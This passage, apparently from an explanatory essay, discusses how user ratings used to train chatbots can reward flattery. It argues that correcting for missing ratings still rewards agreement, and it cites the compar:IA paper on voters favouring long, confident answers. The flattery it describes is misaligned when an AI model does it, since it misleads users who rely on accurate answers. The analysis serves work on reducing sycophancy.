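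Correcting for missing ratings shows a developer what the ratings would have been if every user had rated. If 59% of users would choose the more agreeable answer, a perfect correction yields 59%, and training on that result still rewards agreement. Correction could even make a model more flattering if people who enjoy flattery were less likely to rate.

*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that voters may favour answers that are longer, more confident or full of emojis, even when the information is no better. It notes that many such biases reflect how people judge and are hard to eliminate during data collection. A later rating can help if users have since discovered that an answer misled them, and an annotator can catch a false statement that the user liked. This evidence reduces flattery only if the developer lets it outweigh users'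 immediate approval when the two conflict, for example by rewarding an accurate correction that most users would have marked down.
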